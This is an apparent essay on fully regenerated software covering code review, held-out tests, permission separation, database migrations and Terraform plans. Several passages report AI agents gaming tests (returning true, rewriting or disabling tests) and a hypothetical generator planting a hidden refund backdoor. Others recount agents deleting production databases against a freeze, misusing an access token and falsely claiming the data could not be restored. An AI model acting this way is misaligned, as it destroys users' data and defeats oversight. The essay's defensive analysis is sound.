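Monperrus allows 15 minutes for a specification of 1,500 words, or 100 words a minute. At 40 characters per line, the refund service contains about as much text as 27,000 words of prose. The table uses the same pace for both, so the times for code are probably too low. (The service's figures are invented, as before.)

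| What the reviewer reads | Length | Time per version | Time for 52 weekly versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| requirement 12 | 60 words | 36 seconds | 31 minutes |
| all 40 requirements | 2,400 words | 24 minutes | 21 hours |
| all the code | 27,000 words | 4.5 hours | 234 hours |

Reading every version in full would take one person nearly six working weeks a year. Even if a team requires this, its reviewers may not do it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As their teams came to use AI heavily, the median duration of a review rose by 441.5%, and the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. Faros sells products in this market, so its figures need some caution. Osmani's point is that reviews were skipped because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone had decided to stop reviewing.

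### What a team loses if nobody reads the code

Code review does more than find bugs. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) describes a 2013 study at Microsoft in which developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only 14% of the 570 review comments that the researchers classified were about defects. The rest taught colleagues something, shared context, suggested better approaches or upheld the team's habits. Some of this matters less for regenerated code, because teaching a colleague how a function works is of little use if the generator will replace it next week.

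Reading code also prepares people to repair it. HumanLayer, a company that makes tools for coding agents, stopped reading its agents' code in July 2025. *Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026) reports that a fault then appeared that better prompts and more research couldn't fix, so an engineer had to work through months of unfamiliar code while customers waited. Horthy concludes that people should go back to reading code, but concedes that no available benchmark proves the wider claim that agents let a codebase decay. If the program were fully regenerated every week, the engineer on call would face unfamiliar code each time, but could go back to the previous week's version.

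Reading code misses a lot of bugs too. Anthropic estimated that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Osmani notes that most of these bugs had already got past careful people. Someone reading a full rewrite can also easily overlook what is missing, such as the protection against double payment.

### The dispute over reading code

Monperrus would have people review the specification instead. Correcting an error there affects every later generation, whereas the next model update may replace any line of code a reviewer has checked. Paltenghi and Chandra also think specifications could become the main thing people review. The ones in their experiment were on average 5.6 times shorter than the code changes they described. Paltenghi and Chandra leave to future work whether reviewers who read only the specification make good decisions.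 Such reviewers can find a bad rule but not a place where the generator ignored a good one, so this position depends heavily on the automated checks.

Osmani used to advise reading every generated line, but now thinks the depth of review should depend on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Every change still needs a named person who owns the decision to release it. That person may rely on machines for much of the checking, but has to decide whether the checking is enough. Osmani helps build a coding tool and acknowledges having a stake in the question.

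Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that people can't be responsible for what they don't understand, and can't delegate that understanding to a model. A model can't pay a fine or go to prison, so a person has to answer for its mistakes. Ewerlöf lists four kinds of software that nobody strictly needs to read: personal tools, demonstrations of an idea, throwaway automation and cyberweapons. Ewerlöf includes finance, healthcare and aviation among the fields that tolerate little risk.

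Ewerlöf and Osmani are closer than they sound, because both want more reading where mistakes are costly. They disagree about the usual case, and behind that is the question of whether someone can understand a program well enough from its requirements and its behavior. For some programs they probably can. Stannard, in *Software 2.0*, rarely reads the code of a program that breaks computer commands into their parts, even though an AI assistant uses the result to decide which commands need a person's permission. Stannard gives three conditions that make this reasonable:

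- The program has a narrow job. It analyses the structure of a command without judging whether the command is safe.
- Checking it is cheap. The program can process thousands of recorded commands in under a minute, and every change has to pass the whole collection.
- Mistakes come to light quickly, because Stannard also runs the assistant and adds each new failure to the collection.

Stannard still checks whether other developers can easily use the program and whether the assistant asks for permission unnecessarily. Stannard thinks most projects don't meet the conditions, particularly those that handle customers' data and connect to outside systems. In the refund service, the 300 lines that decide whether a purchase qualifies come close to meeting them, but the payment code does not.

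### What OpenAI and StrongDM still inspect

A team at OpenAI built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that three engineers started the work and that agents made roughly 1,500 changes. Reading a million lines once, at the pace in the table above, would take one person 28 working weeks, or around two fifths of those three engineers' combined time. People may review changes but don't have to, and the agents often merge their own work. The agents also write the tests, the test server's configuration, the review comments and the scripts that manage the repository. People set priorities, turn users' complaints into acceptance criteria and check the outcomes.

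Lopopolo gives more detail in an interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*. People read a sample of the code after it has been merged, to see where the agents are struggling, although the interview's title includes "0% human review". A person also creates each release and has to approve a short trial of the app before the team distributes it. The reviewing agents have instructions to lean toward merging and leave out minor problems, and the agent that wrote the code may reject their advice. The instructions were a fix for agents arguing without ever finishing, but they make these reviewers' approval weaker evidence than it looks.

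Monperrus cites this project as an example of code that a team could regenerate. But Lopopolo describes agents repeatedly editing one codebase, so its older parts build up some history in use.

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, has an even stricter rule. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, states that people must neither write nor review the code. The team began with ordinary tests, but the agents found shortcuts such as `return true`, which makes a function give the expected answer without doing any work. It then moved to scenarios, which are complete stories of how someone uses the product. It often stores them outside the codebase and has a language model judge the results. The measure of success is

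satisfaction = observed runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs

The StrongDM team's agents built working imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs, so that the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team and expresses surprise that security software was built this way.

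It is less clear what people at StrongDM still inspect. StrongDM says people define the purpose, scenarios and constraints. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that approved it or built the imitation service used in the test. Both could be true if people outline the scenarios and agents fill them in, but then an error in an imitation service could cause the same mistake in the code and its test.

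Satisfaction would also be a poor measure for the refund service. If one request in 20,000 is a repeat, version 2 could issue a second refund for every repeat and still score 99.995%. It might even score 100%, because customers who get two refunds have little reason to complain.

Neither company says in its account how many faults reached users, so the two projects show that a team can work this way, but not how safe it is.

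### How automated checks fail

A check on generated code is of little use if the generator can influence the check. The most common case is a generator that writes its own tests. Suppose a service must round partial refunds to whole cents, but the requirement doesn't specify the direction. A generator that rounds down will probably also write a test for rounding down, and the test will pass.

Even if people write the tests, a generator that can see them may fit the code to the test examples, as StrongDM's agents did. A program could pass the test for repeated requests by recognising the one request ID that the test uses.

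A second model can review the code, but it may miss the same problems as the first. Osmani warns that a loop in which models write, review and approve code can produce wrong results with high confidence, and so recommends using reviewers of different kinds. Osmani cites an engineer who ran four commercial AI reviewers on 146 real changes. Of the 617 places they flagged in the code, 93.4% were flagged by just one tool, which is a good reason to use more than one. If most of those findings were real, the small overlap also suggests that many other problems escaped all four. Adding tools won't close another gap that *Agentic Code Review* mentions, which is that a model reviews the code it is given and rarely detects a requirement that nobody wrote.

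People and models also suggest different improvements in code review. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found little overlap between the suggestions of human reviewers and those of ChatGPT, and predicts that ChatGPT will add to the work of review because someone has to deal with its extra comments.

An agent can undermine a check most directly by changing it. It may change what the program does and then "fix" the test to match, so Osmani advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to code. An agent that also controls the test server's configuration, as OpenAI's do, could turn off a failing test.

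### Held-out tests and separate permissions

A held-out test is one that the generator never sees. Horthy describes how developers use such tests to score coding models in training, and the shop could adapt the procedure:

1. Give the generator the specification and the visible tests, but not the held-out ones.
2. Save the code it produces and discard any changes it made to test files.
3. Restore the visible tests from a protected copy and add the held-out tests.
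4. Run everything on a machine that the generator can't reach.
5. Accept the code only if both sets of tests pass.

Horthy also mentions a benchmark that requires an agent's new tests to fail on the old code. The shop can apply the same rule to requirement 12. A test that checks that the software refuses a refund on day 15 should fail on version 1. If it passes there, it isn't testing the change.

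Held-out tests become less reliable as the generator receives the details of each failure and tries again, because those details gradually reveal what the tests contain. The shop could report only which requirement failed, replace some of the tests regularly, and keep a few that it runs just once, before release. The number of attempts in the provenance record helps an auditor judge how much to trust a pass.

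None of this works unless the organization separates permissions. The generator needs to read the specification and write code, but it doesn't need to edit the specification, the evaluation suite or the provenance record, and it shouldn't have the attestation signing key or the release password. A separate account should run the checks, and a person should approve every change to them. Tests that an agent proposes can go into the same queue as proposed requirements.

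### Reviewing code against the specification

An AI reviewer is more useful if it knows what the code is supposed to do. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *SGCR*, tested this at HiThink Research, a company in China, with 140 rules that experienced developers had written for its Java code. The rules cover coding standards, security, speed and some business logic. The system reviews code in two ways:

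- Several copies of a model check the code against the rules, and another model merges their findings. If there are too many rules for one prompt, the system splits them into groups so that the model doesn't overlook any.
- A model looks for problems without seeing the rules. The system then searches for rules related to each suspected problem, and further models decide whether it is real.

The measure was how many suggestions developers adopted.

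| Reviewer | Suggestions adopted |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 42% (117 of 279) |
| Rules first | 37% |
| Problems first | 29% |
| Same model without rules | 22% (55 of 248) |

Written rules made the comments more acceptable. But adoption doesn't measure how many defects the reviewer caught or missed, and developers may find it easier to accept a comment that cites a company rule.

When software is regenerated, the problems-first method may dismiss a real problem because no requirement covers it. A model reading version 2 might well suspect that repeated requests cause double payments. The system would look for a related rule, find none among the 40 requirements, and perhaps dismiss the suspicion as unfounded. The shop should instead send any serious suspicion with no matching requirement to a person, because the specification may have a gap.

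Meta's system ARCTIC, described in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026), works in the opposite direction, from the code back to the purpose. One model reads the conversation and related documents, but not the code, and infers what the developer wanted. Another describes what the code does without seeing the conversation. A third compares the two accounts and scores the difference from 0 to 100, counting both instructions the agent didn't follow and risky changes that nobody requested. On 118 changes, its ratings agreed closely with people's (a weighted kappa of 0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement). A separate part of the system picks out the few regions of the code most worth a person's time.

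ARCTIC reviews individual changes, but the shop could use the same idea on a whole program. If a model had described version 1 without seeing the requirements, the description might have included "returns the earlier answer to a repeated request". No requirement matches that, so the shop would have found the missing rule before replacing the code. The method is less reliable on code that hides its purpose, because the model has to recognise what the code does. Maddila and colleagues report no defects so far from changes that their own authors reviewed with ARCTIC's help. This is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for defects.

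### Whether a security check covers the next version

If a security scan finds nothing wrong with version 2, the shop might hope to skip the scan for version 3, since the generator and nearly all the requirements are the same. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Three open-weight models each wrote three C++ programs for each of 851 programming-contest tasks, and the researchers compared the results with programs written by people. One check used sanitizers, tools that watch a program run and report faults such as writing outside its reserved memory.

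Sanitizers reported faults in 9.3% of the generated programs that compiled and 2.6% of those written by people. Each model's rate changed little across the three rounds. Gemma's, for example, stayed between 8.2% and 8.9%. A team can therefore learn something about a generator from its past record.

But a stable overall rate doesn't reveal whether the same tasks fail each time, and the researchers don't report that. The shop will release only versions that pass its tests, so the more relevant figure is that 1.8% of the generated programs that passed every test still had a fault (14 of 764). For people's programs it was 3.6% (27 of 748), though only 19% of the generated programs passed every test, compared with 75% of people's. Two extreme cases would both produce a steady 1.8%:

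- The same 1.8% of tasks fail every time. One clean scan would then be enough until the specification or the generator changed.
- Every new program has a 1.8% chance of a fault, whatever happened before. A clean scan of version 2 would then be no evidence about version 3, and a year of weekly versions would have a 61% chance of including at least one fault.

The truth probably lies between the two cases, because some tasks are harder than others. The study's figures come from older models and short programs, so they don't predict the refund service's rate. Since the study can't rule out the second case, the shop should scan every version, which takes little human effort because machines do it.

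Machine checking should also use more than one kind of scan. Among 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, sanitizers flagged 657. A bounded model checker, which searches for inputs that would cause a fault within a limited number of steps, flagged 1,280. Both flagged only 120 of the same programs. Part of the disagreement arose because the model checker gave no verdict on 438 of the programs that only the sanitizers flagged, and because it considered inputs that the contest rules exclude. But it also passed 99 programs in which the sanitizers had found a fault. Tools that examine code without running it rated the models' programs about as safe as people's, or safer, and so missed the difference that the sanitizers found.

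### If the generator is untrustworthy

The faults discussed so far were accidents, but a generator could also add something harmful on purpose, either because someone has tampered with it or because its training gave it aims that its developers didn't intend. None of the studies in this section tested a generator that was trying to hide something.

Full regeneration makes this risk harder to control. Each rewrite could introduce something unrequested anywhere in 4,000 lines. Trust in the code no longer accumulates, because no lines carry over from the previous version. With weekly versions, the shop would have about 208,000 new lines to trust over a year. Lopopolo similarly says that replacing an outside library with newly generated code puts a team's confidence "back to zero".

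An untrustworthy generator can also do harm by misbehaving only rarely. If it added a hidden way to collect refunds in one run out of 100 (an invented rate), the chance of at least one such version in a year of weekly regeneration would be 41%. A test of ten runs would miss it about 90% of the time. The added code could pass every test, as Panda's planted code showed, and might be gone from the next week's version.

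One advantage of regeneration is that a full rewrite removes a harmful line unless the generator adds it again, whereas the line could stay in maintained code for years. This helps against a single bad run or a careless programmer, but not against a generator that repeatedly produces harmful code.

The shop can limit the damage even if it doesn't detect the addition. It can allow the refund service to contact only the payment provider and its own database, enforce a daily payment limit with a check outside the generated code, and refuse any library that isn't on an approved list. Using a reviewing model from a different developer makes it less likely that the generator and the reviewer share a hidden problem. Anchored regeneration of the payment code also helps, because a person can then read everything new.

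### What to read at each level of risk

Osmani suggests a change to a setting needs only an automatic check and a glance, while a change to payment code needs tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who owns the system. The table extends these levels of review to regenerated code. At every level, a named person approves the release, and the provenance record includes what they read. If the payment code takes up 700 of the refund service's 4,000 lines (an invented figure), reading those 700 lines takes at least 47 minutes, which is realistic for an occasional rewrite but hard to keep up every week.

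| Level of risk | Example from the shop | What people read | What machines check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low:** a mistake harms nobody and is easy to undo | a one-off chart of last month's refunds | the result | visible tests and a basic scan |
| **Moderate:** customers may notice, but the team can correct it | the layout of the refund page | the specification change, changes to tests, and one example of each unexplained difference | the above, plus a comparison with the old version and one AI reviewer |
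| **High, but fully testable:** mistakes cost money, and the team can test every case | the 300 lines that decide whether a purchase qualifies | the above, plus the table of expected results and a sample of the code | the above, plus all 600 cases, held-out tests and limits on what the code can access |
| **Severe:** mistakes are hard to undo, or the code handles money, secrets or permissions | payments and the list of requests already paid | the above, plus every new or changed line, and the whole component after a full rewrite | the above, plus a second AI reviewer from another developer and several kinds of security scan |

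## Changing stored data and shared interfaces

The shop can replace all 4,000 lines of the refund service, but it can't regenerate the records of last year's refunds. Those records are part of the service's state, meaning the stored data and live resources that outlast the code and can't be recreated from the specification. Every new version has to work with the data earlier versions left in the database.

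If the shop kept only what Fowler lists (the specification, evaluations, provenance record and shared contracts), it could rebuild a working service, but that service would have no record of any refund. The team also needs to keep the data and its schema, the declared structure of stored data or of messages between programs.

A schema change is backward compatible if new code can read data written by old code, and forward compatible if old code can read data written by new code. The refund service needs both, because version 2 has to read last year's records, and customers who haven't updated their app will send old-style requests and receive new-style answers. If the shop finds a fault in version 2 and goes back to version 1, version 1 also has to read everything version 2 stored.

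### How message formats identify a field

Protocol Buffers is a format for messages between programs. If the customer's app used it, a refund request might have this definition (invented, like all the refund details below):

```
message RefundRequest {
  int64 purchase = 1;
  int64 amount_cents = 2;
  string request_id = 3;
}
```

The numbers 1 to 3 are permanent field labels. A message contains the number 2 and a value, but not the name `amount_cents`, so a team can rename a field without breaking anything. But the team must never change the number of a field already in use, according to Protocol Buffers' *Language Guide (proto 3)*.

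Suppose a generator rewrites this definition and lists the amount first, as number 1, and the purchase second. An old copy of the app requests a $9.99 refund on purchase 48213. The new service reads this as a request for a $482.13 refund on purchase 999. No error appears, because both values are valid whole numbers and the format can't detect that the two programs use different definitions. The guide calls a parsing error the best case, and lists corrupted data and leaked personal information among the other possible outcomes. It also mentions that people sometimes renumber fields just to make the order look nicer. A generator that hasn't seen the old definition could renumber them by accident.

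When a team deletes a field, it should add a line such as `reserved 3;`, which makes the compiler reject any later reuse of the field's number. The line is there because of messages that older programs wrote, so a generator couldn't infer the need for it from a description of the program's current behavior alone.

Apache Avro, another data format, identifies fields by name instead. The schema that the writing program used, called the writer's schema, has to accompany the data. The reading program has its own reader's schema, and Avro resolves the differences as follows:

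- If both schemas have a field with the same name, the reader gets its value, converted if necessary.
- If only the writer's schema has the field, the reader ignores it.
- If only the reader's schema has the field, the reader uses the field's default value. If there is no default, Avro signals an error.

Under these rules, a default can hide a mistake. Suppose version 2 renames `amount` to `amount_cents` in its reader's schema. Without a default, the service fails on the first old record, which alerts the team to the problem. If the generator has added a default of 0, the service reads every old refund as 0 cents. The correct solution is an alias, which records the field's earlier name, but Apache Avro makes support for aliases optional, so the team has to check that its library uses them.

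A change can therefore be harmless in one format and damaging in the other:

| Change | Protocol Buffers, binary form | Avro |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a field | safe | the reader gets a default or an error, unless it uses an alias |
| Reorder the fields | safe if each keeps its number | safe |
| Add a field | safe | new code needs a default to read old data |
| Remove a field | safe if nobody reuses its number | old code needs a default to read new data |
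| Allow larger whole numbers | old code may cut off large values | old code signals an error |

In Protocol Buffers, a team can manage the last change by updating every reader before any program writes a large value. The guide advises against it for formats that outsiders use, because the team can't know when all of those users have updated.

A Protocol Buffers program built with an older message definition normally keeps fields it doesn't recognise and passes them on, but it loses them if it converts the message to JSON or copies it field by field into a new one. Two generated versions that differ only in how they copy messages could therefore pass the same tests, and the difference would appear only when another team adds a field and one version drops it.

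These rules also ensure only that data can still be read. Removing `request_id` and reserving its number is safe under the guide's rules, even though the service could then no longer recognise a repeated request.

### Why the end state isn't enough

Database schemas consist mainly of tables with named columns. A migration is a set of statements that changes a database from one schema to another. Atlas' *Declarative (State-based) vs Versioned Migrations* describes two ways of producing one. With a declarative tool, the team writes down the schema it wants, and the tool compares it with the existing database and generates the statements. With versioned migrations, the team keeps an ordered series of files containing the statements, and each database runs the files it hasn't run yet.

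The declarative approach saves work. SQLite, a small database program, has no direct way to change a column's default value, so developers usually create a new table, copy the rows, delete the old table and rename the new one. With Atlas, a developer only edits the default, and the tool plans those steps.

Full regeneration is declarative in the same sense, because the team describes the program it wants without saying how to change the old one into it. That works for code if nothing in the old code has to survive, but it is riskier for stored data such as a table of refunds.

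Suppose version 1 stores 200,000 past refunds in a table called `refunds`, with each amount in cents in a column called `amount`. The generator of version 2 prefers the name `amount_cents`. A comparison of the two schemas shows that one column has gone and another has appeared, which fits two quite different intentions:

| Intention | Statements | Past refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Give the column a new name | `ALTER TABLE refunds RENAME COLUMN amount TO amount_cents;` | all amounts survive |
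| Delete the column and add an unrelated one | `ALTER TABLE refunds DROP COLUMN amount;` `ALTER TABLE refunds ADD COLUMN amount_cents bigint NOT NULL DEFAULT 0;` | every amount becomes 0 |

Both leave a table with the same columns, so checking the result against the desired schema can't reveal the wrong choice. Both also work on an empty table, which is what most automated tests start with. In production, the second choice would erase every amount. The service would then have only zeros to add up when enforcing its limit on total refunds for a purchase, so it could pay customers in full again for purchases it had already refunded.

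Renaming a column isn't always the right migration. If version 1 had stored dollars and version 2 stored cents, a rename alone would turn a $10 refund into 10 cents, so the migration would also have to multiply the values by 100. The schemas don't show the units unless somebody wrote them down.

Tools handle this ambiguity differently. *Auto Generating Migrations*, the manual for the Python tool Alembic, warns that a renamed column comes out as an addition and a deletion, and that people must always review the generated file. Earlier versions of Prisma, a tool for TypeScript programs, also produced an addition and a deletion by default. Daily Dev Tips shows a typical correction, in which a developer replaces the generated `DROP COLUMN "title"` and `ADD COLUMN "name"` with a single `RENAME COLUMN`.

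According to Prisma's *migration plan*, Prisma 8 now prompts the user to choose between renaming and deleting a field, instead of guessing, before it writes a migration that would lose data. If it can't prompt anyone, as on an automated server, it stops with an error until someone specifies `--rename` or `--delete` for that field.

Alembic's manual also warns that if a database contains tables missing from the program's own definitions, Alembic normally proposes to delete them. Version 2 came from 40 requirements that never mention the list of paid requests, so its definitions probably wouldn't include that table. If the team ran the comparison and accepted the result, the shop would lose both the protection against double payment and the data needed to restore it.

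With ordered files, someone has to resolve the ambiguity only once, because the file records the choice to rename and every copy of the database gets the same change. Atlas recommends a combination in which developers declare the schema they want, the tool drafts a migration file, and people review and correct the file before anything runs. This suits regenerated software because the generator can propose a new schema each time while the team keeps the history of how the real database reached its current state.

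### Renaming a column while both versions run

Even the correct rename can cause an outage. Large services usually update their servers a few at a time, so for a while some run version 1 and others version 2. Once the column has its new name, every server still running version 1 fails when it queries `amount`. According to Liquibase's *What is Expand-Contract Pattern?*, renaming in one step works in a system without live traffic but breaks when old and new code run together.

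The established solution is to support both designs for a time. Hodgson (2023) explains the name expand/contract: the team first expands the system to handle the old and new schemas, and removes the old one only when every part can use the new one. For the refund service, the sequence would be:

1. Add the new column, and allow it to be empty because version 1 won't fill it: `ALTER TABLE refunds ADD COLUMN amount_cents bigint;`
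2. Release code that writes every amount to both columns but still reads `amount`.
3. When no server runs version 1 any more, copy the old values: `UPDATE refunds SET amount_cents = amount WHERE amount_cents IS NULL;`
4. Release code that reads `amount_cents` and still writes both.
5. When nothing reads `amount`, release code that no longer writes it, and then run `ALTER TABLE refunds DROP COLUMN amount;`

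The team has to start the double writing before it copies, because otherwise any refund that version 1 recorded after the copy would have no value in the new column. While both columns exist, the team can also compare them row by row, which a one-step rename doesn't allow. It should find no differences before it goes on to step 4.

The same order matters in smaller migrations. In an example from Prisma's *Editing a migration*, a text column called `role` replaces a yes-or-no column called `isAdmin`. The developer has to move the planned deletion of `isAdmin` below the copying step, or the values would be deleted before they could be copied. Prisma also leaves the developer to decide what value existing rows get. If a new display-name column is required, for example, the schema would accept either "Anonymous" or an email address as the name for existing users.

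Expand-and-contract creates a problem for teams that regenerate code from a specification. The refund service needs a different version of its code for each of steps 2, 4 and 5, but a specification of only the final design doesn't require the service to write to both columns. If the shop regenerates the service for an unrelated reason between steps 2 and 4, the new version might write only `amount_cents`, and any server still reading `amount` would miss new refunds. The shop should therefore add a temporary requirement, with its own test: "Until the team deletes the column `amount`, the service writes each refund to both `amount` and `amount_cents`."

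### What researchers have measured

Most published measurements concern translation from one database product to another, which is a different task from changing the schema of a database that holds live data. *Fine-tuned LLM-based Code Migration Framework* (2025) tested eight models or model versions and a conventional tool, Ora2PG, on converting 1,802 files of Oracle code to PostgreSQL. Of these files, 1,425 had at most 100 lines and 165 had more than 200. Most models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on BLEU, which rates from 0 to 1 how closely the wording matches a reference translation. A tuned version of Qwen did best and Ora2PG did worst.

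BLEU is a weak measure of safety. A long migration that matches its reference except for one `DROP COLUMN` would score very well, while a correct migration could score badly because it uses different statements from the reference.

A team may also want a model to check the specifications from which other models write the new database code. *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (2026) tests such checkers on 494 pairs of examples, using 19 measures of quality. It compares three model judges with a trivial rule that always reports a problem, which is a sensible baseline because it never misses a fault.

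Supabase (2026), a database company, tests coding agents on practical tasks, such as building a schema or fixing the rules on who can read a table. On its leaderboard of 4 August, OpenAI's Codex passed every task, so the best agents can evidently write competent database code. But a migration has to run while customers are using the database, and even correct statements can interrupt the service. For example, Prisma's ordinary command for building an index blocks all writes to the table until it finishes.

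None of these results shows how often AI-written migrations lose existing data. To estimate this, researchers could give agents filled databases and pairs of schemas, some that rename columns and some that delete them, and count the values that survive. Until someone does, teams have to test each migration on their own data.

### Keeping the history and approving deletions

The shop should treat its migrations and message definitions as a permanent record that the generator can add to but not rewrite. A model might merge thirty old migration files into one. That would work for new databases, but existing ones have already run the original thirty and won't run them again. Prisma enforces part of this rule by storing a hash of each migration and refusing to run one whose compiled statements someone has changed by hand. If a migration proves wrong after a database has run it, the shop has to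 correct it with a new migration.

Before each release, the shop can run the new migration on a recent copy of the production data, with customers' details replaced. It should count the rows and add up last year's refunds before and after the migration. If the total falls to zero, the migration has deleted the amounts, and if it is off by a factor of 100, someone has confused dollars with cents. The copy should include the oldest records, which are the most likely to be in a format that everyone has forgotten.

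The shop needs a similar test for old clients. It can replay requests from every version of the app still in use and ask the app's developers what they rely on. *Consumer-Driven Contracts* argues that the usual precautions against breaking clients don't tell a service's developers how those clients use it. Here, asking might have revealed the rule on repeated requests, because whoever wrote the app's retry code presumably expected the service to pay only once.

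Deletion needs a person's approval, and recent accidents show what happens when agents can delete without it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) recounts three of them:

- In July 2025, an agent from Replit deleted the production database of an application belonging to the founder of SaaStr, despite a freeze on changes. It then said that the data couldn't be restored, which was wrong.
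- In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a production database and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later from a copy that they held internally.
- In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held both the database and its backups. The hosting provider had its own backups.

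All three cases were failures of access control, not misread renames. In the last two, the data survived only because the provider had copies the agent could not access.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for Prisma, describes an agent that dropped 87 tables after being asked to change one field. Madden blames tools whose warnings include the option that overrides them, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to finish its task adds the option. Prisma 8 labels every operation that destroys data, and a migration won't start unless the database is in the exact state the migration was written for.

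These protections are useful, but they don't guarantee that a person makes the decision. When Prisma 8 stops for confirmation of a deleted column, its error message lists the options that would let it continue, so an agent could add `--delete` itself. That flag is less dangerous than the older options because it covers only the named field and produces a file that people can review before it runs. The shop still has to make sure someone reviews it, by keeping the production password away from the agent and having a separate account run only approved migrations.

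Before approving `DROP COLUMN amount`, the last step of the rename, a person should see that the two columns match in every row, that no running program has read the old one recently, and that there is a backup the agent can't delete. If any of that is missing, keeping the old column for another month does very little harm.

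## Applying a new version to a running system

Once the shop has approved the new code and the migration, someone has to install both on servers that customers are already using. A program that passed every test can still fail in production because of a wrong setting in a server, network, database or access rule. The people who run such systems switched from editing them to replacing them more than a decade ago, so some of their methods can be used for regenerated software.

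### From hand-tended servers to replaced ones

*Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code* (Fowler, 2013) describes what happens to servers that administrators repair by hand. Someone edits a configuration file during an outage and means to add the change to the official setup later. Only one person knows about some of the scheduled jobs. Eventually nobody dares to replace the server because nobody fully understands how it works.

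With infrastructure as code, a team declares its servers, networks and databases in files, and a tool makes the real ones match. Early tools such as Puppet and Chef did this by repeatedly applying the declared settings to running servers. According to *Configuration Synchronization*, this also reverts any change someone has made outside the tool. But the tools corrected only the declared settings.

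*Phoenix Server* (2012), on the website of Martin Fowler (a different programmer from Chad Fowler), therefore recommends regularly destroying servers and rebuilding them from scratch, which also removes changes nobody listed. *Immutable Server* (2013) advises never changing a server once it is running. Instead, the team changes the base image (the template for new servers), tests it, starts new servers from it and shuts down the old ones. Chad Fowler's essay appeared ten days later, and O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* credits it with the name "immutable infrastructure". Chad Fowler told InfoQ that if someone does change a server by hand, the team should mark it for disposal.

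Replacement became routine partly because teams practised it. In *What Handcrafted Servers Taught Us About Handcrafted Code*, Majors (2026), co-founder of the software company Honeycomb, says an unreliable server in the company's messaging system kept waking its engineers. Honeycomb now kills the oldest server in that system every Tuesday at noon, so the engineers know that recovery works.

### How Terraform plans a change

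Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is the most widely used tool for declaring cloud infrastructure. A change goes through five steps:

1. **Configuration.** The team edits the files that declare each resource, such as a server or a database.
2. **State file.** Terraform looks up which real object belongs to each declared resource. It needs this record because many cloud resources carry no label that would identify them, as HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains.
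3. **Plan.** Terraform reads the current settings of those objects, compares them with the configuration and lists the actions that would make them match.
4. **Approval.** A person reads the plan and types "yes".
5. **Apply.** Terraform carries out the actions and updates the state file.

HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* gives the rules that determine the actions:

| Resource | Action |
|---|---|
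| in the configuration but not in the state file | create it |
| in the state file but not in the configuration | destroy it |
| in both, with a changed setting | update it in place |
| in both, with a changed setting that the cloud provider can't update | destroy it and create a new one |

Suppose the shop's Terraform configuration calls the refund database `refunds`, and a generator rewrites the files to call it `refund_db`, with the same settings. Unless the new files explicitly declare the rename, Terraform plans to destroy `refunds`, because it is no longer in the configuration, and create an empty `refund_db`. Some migration tools treat a renamed column in much the same way. Someone comparing the old and new files would see a clearer name and might not realize that applying them would delete the data.

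It is better to audit the plan than the configuration, because the same configuration can lead to different actions. It creates everything in an empty cloud account and does nothing in one that already matches. Terraform's code contains the rules but not the state of the shop's account. The plan combines the configuration, the rules and the account's state into a list of effects that someone can read before any of them happen. In this case it would end with "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy", which should alarm anyone who expected a rename.

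A plan can also go out of date. Teams often make an early plan for code review, and HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that other changes in the meantime may alter the result. The shop should save the final plan to a file, review it, and apply exactly that file. The shop's provenance record can then include the file's hash. The file needs protection because it may contain passwords in plain text.

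Passing a saved plan to Terraform counts as approval. The `-auto-approve` option skips the confirmation prompt, and HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* notes that this includes deletions.

### Automatic checks and protection against deletion

Software can check a plan before a person reads it. HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, compares each plan with rules the organisation has written. HashiCorp's *Policy enforcement overview* gives the example of banning new deployments on Fridays. A rule can be advisory, mandatory unless someone with permission overrides it, or strictly mandatory. For the refund service, a strictly mandatory rule against any plan that destroys or replaces a database would catch the accidental rename.

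These checks can't cover values that the cloud provider assigns only when it creates a resource, such as a network port. HashiCorp's *Compare policy frameworks* describes a newer kind of rule that also runs after the apply step, when it can report a violation but can no longer block the change.

Terraform also has a `prevent_destroy` setting that makes it reject any plan that would destroy a particular resource. But the setting is part of that resource's configuration, so deleting the configuration also removes the setting. A generator that replaces `refunds` with `refund_db` would remove the old database's protection in the same edit, and Terraform would then destroy the database.

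The shop therefore needs protection outside the generated files. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers a setting on the database itself that blocks deletion until someone turns it off. It blocks requests from the website, the command line or another program, according to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018). An agent with full administrative access could turn the setting off, so the shop should not give the agent permission to change it.

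### Emergency edits that the next run erases

Suppose an attacker floods the refund service with requests one night, and an engineer uses the cloud provider's website to block the attacker's addresses. The configuration still contains the old access rules. When the shop next runs Terraform, perhaps to release version 2, Terraform restores those rules and removes the block.

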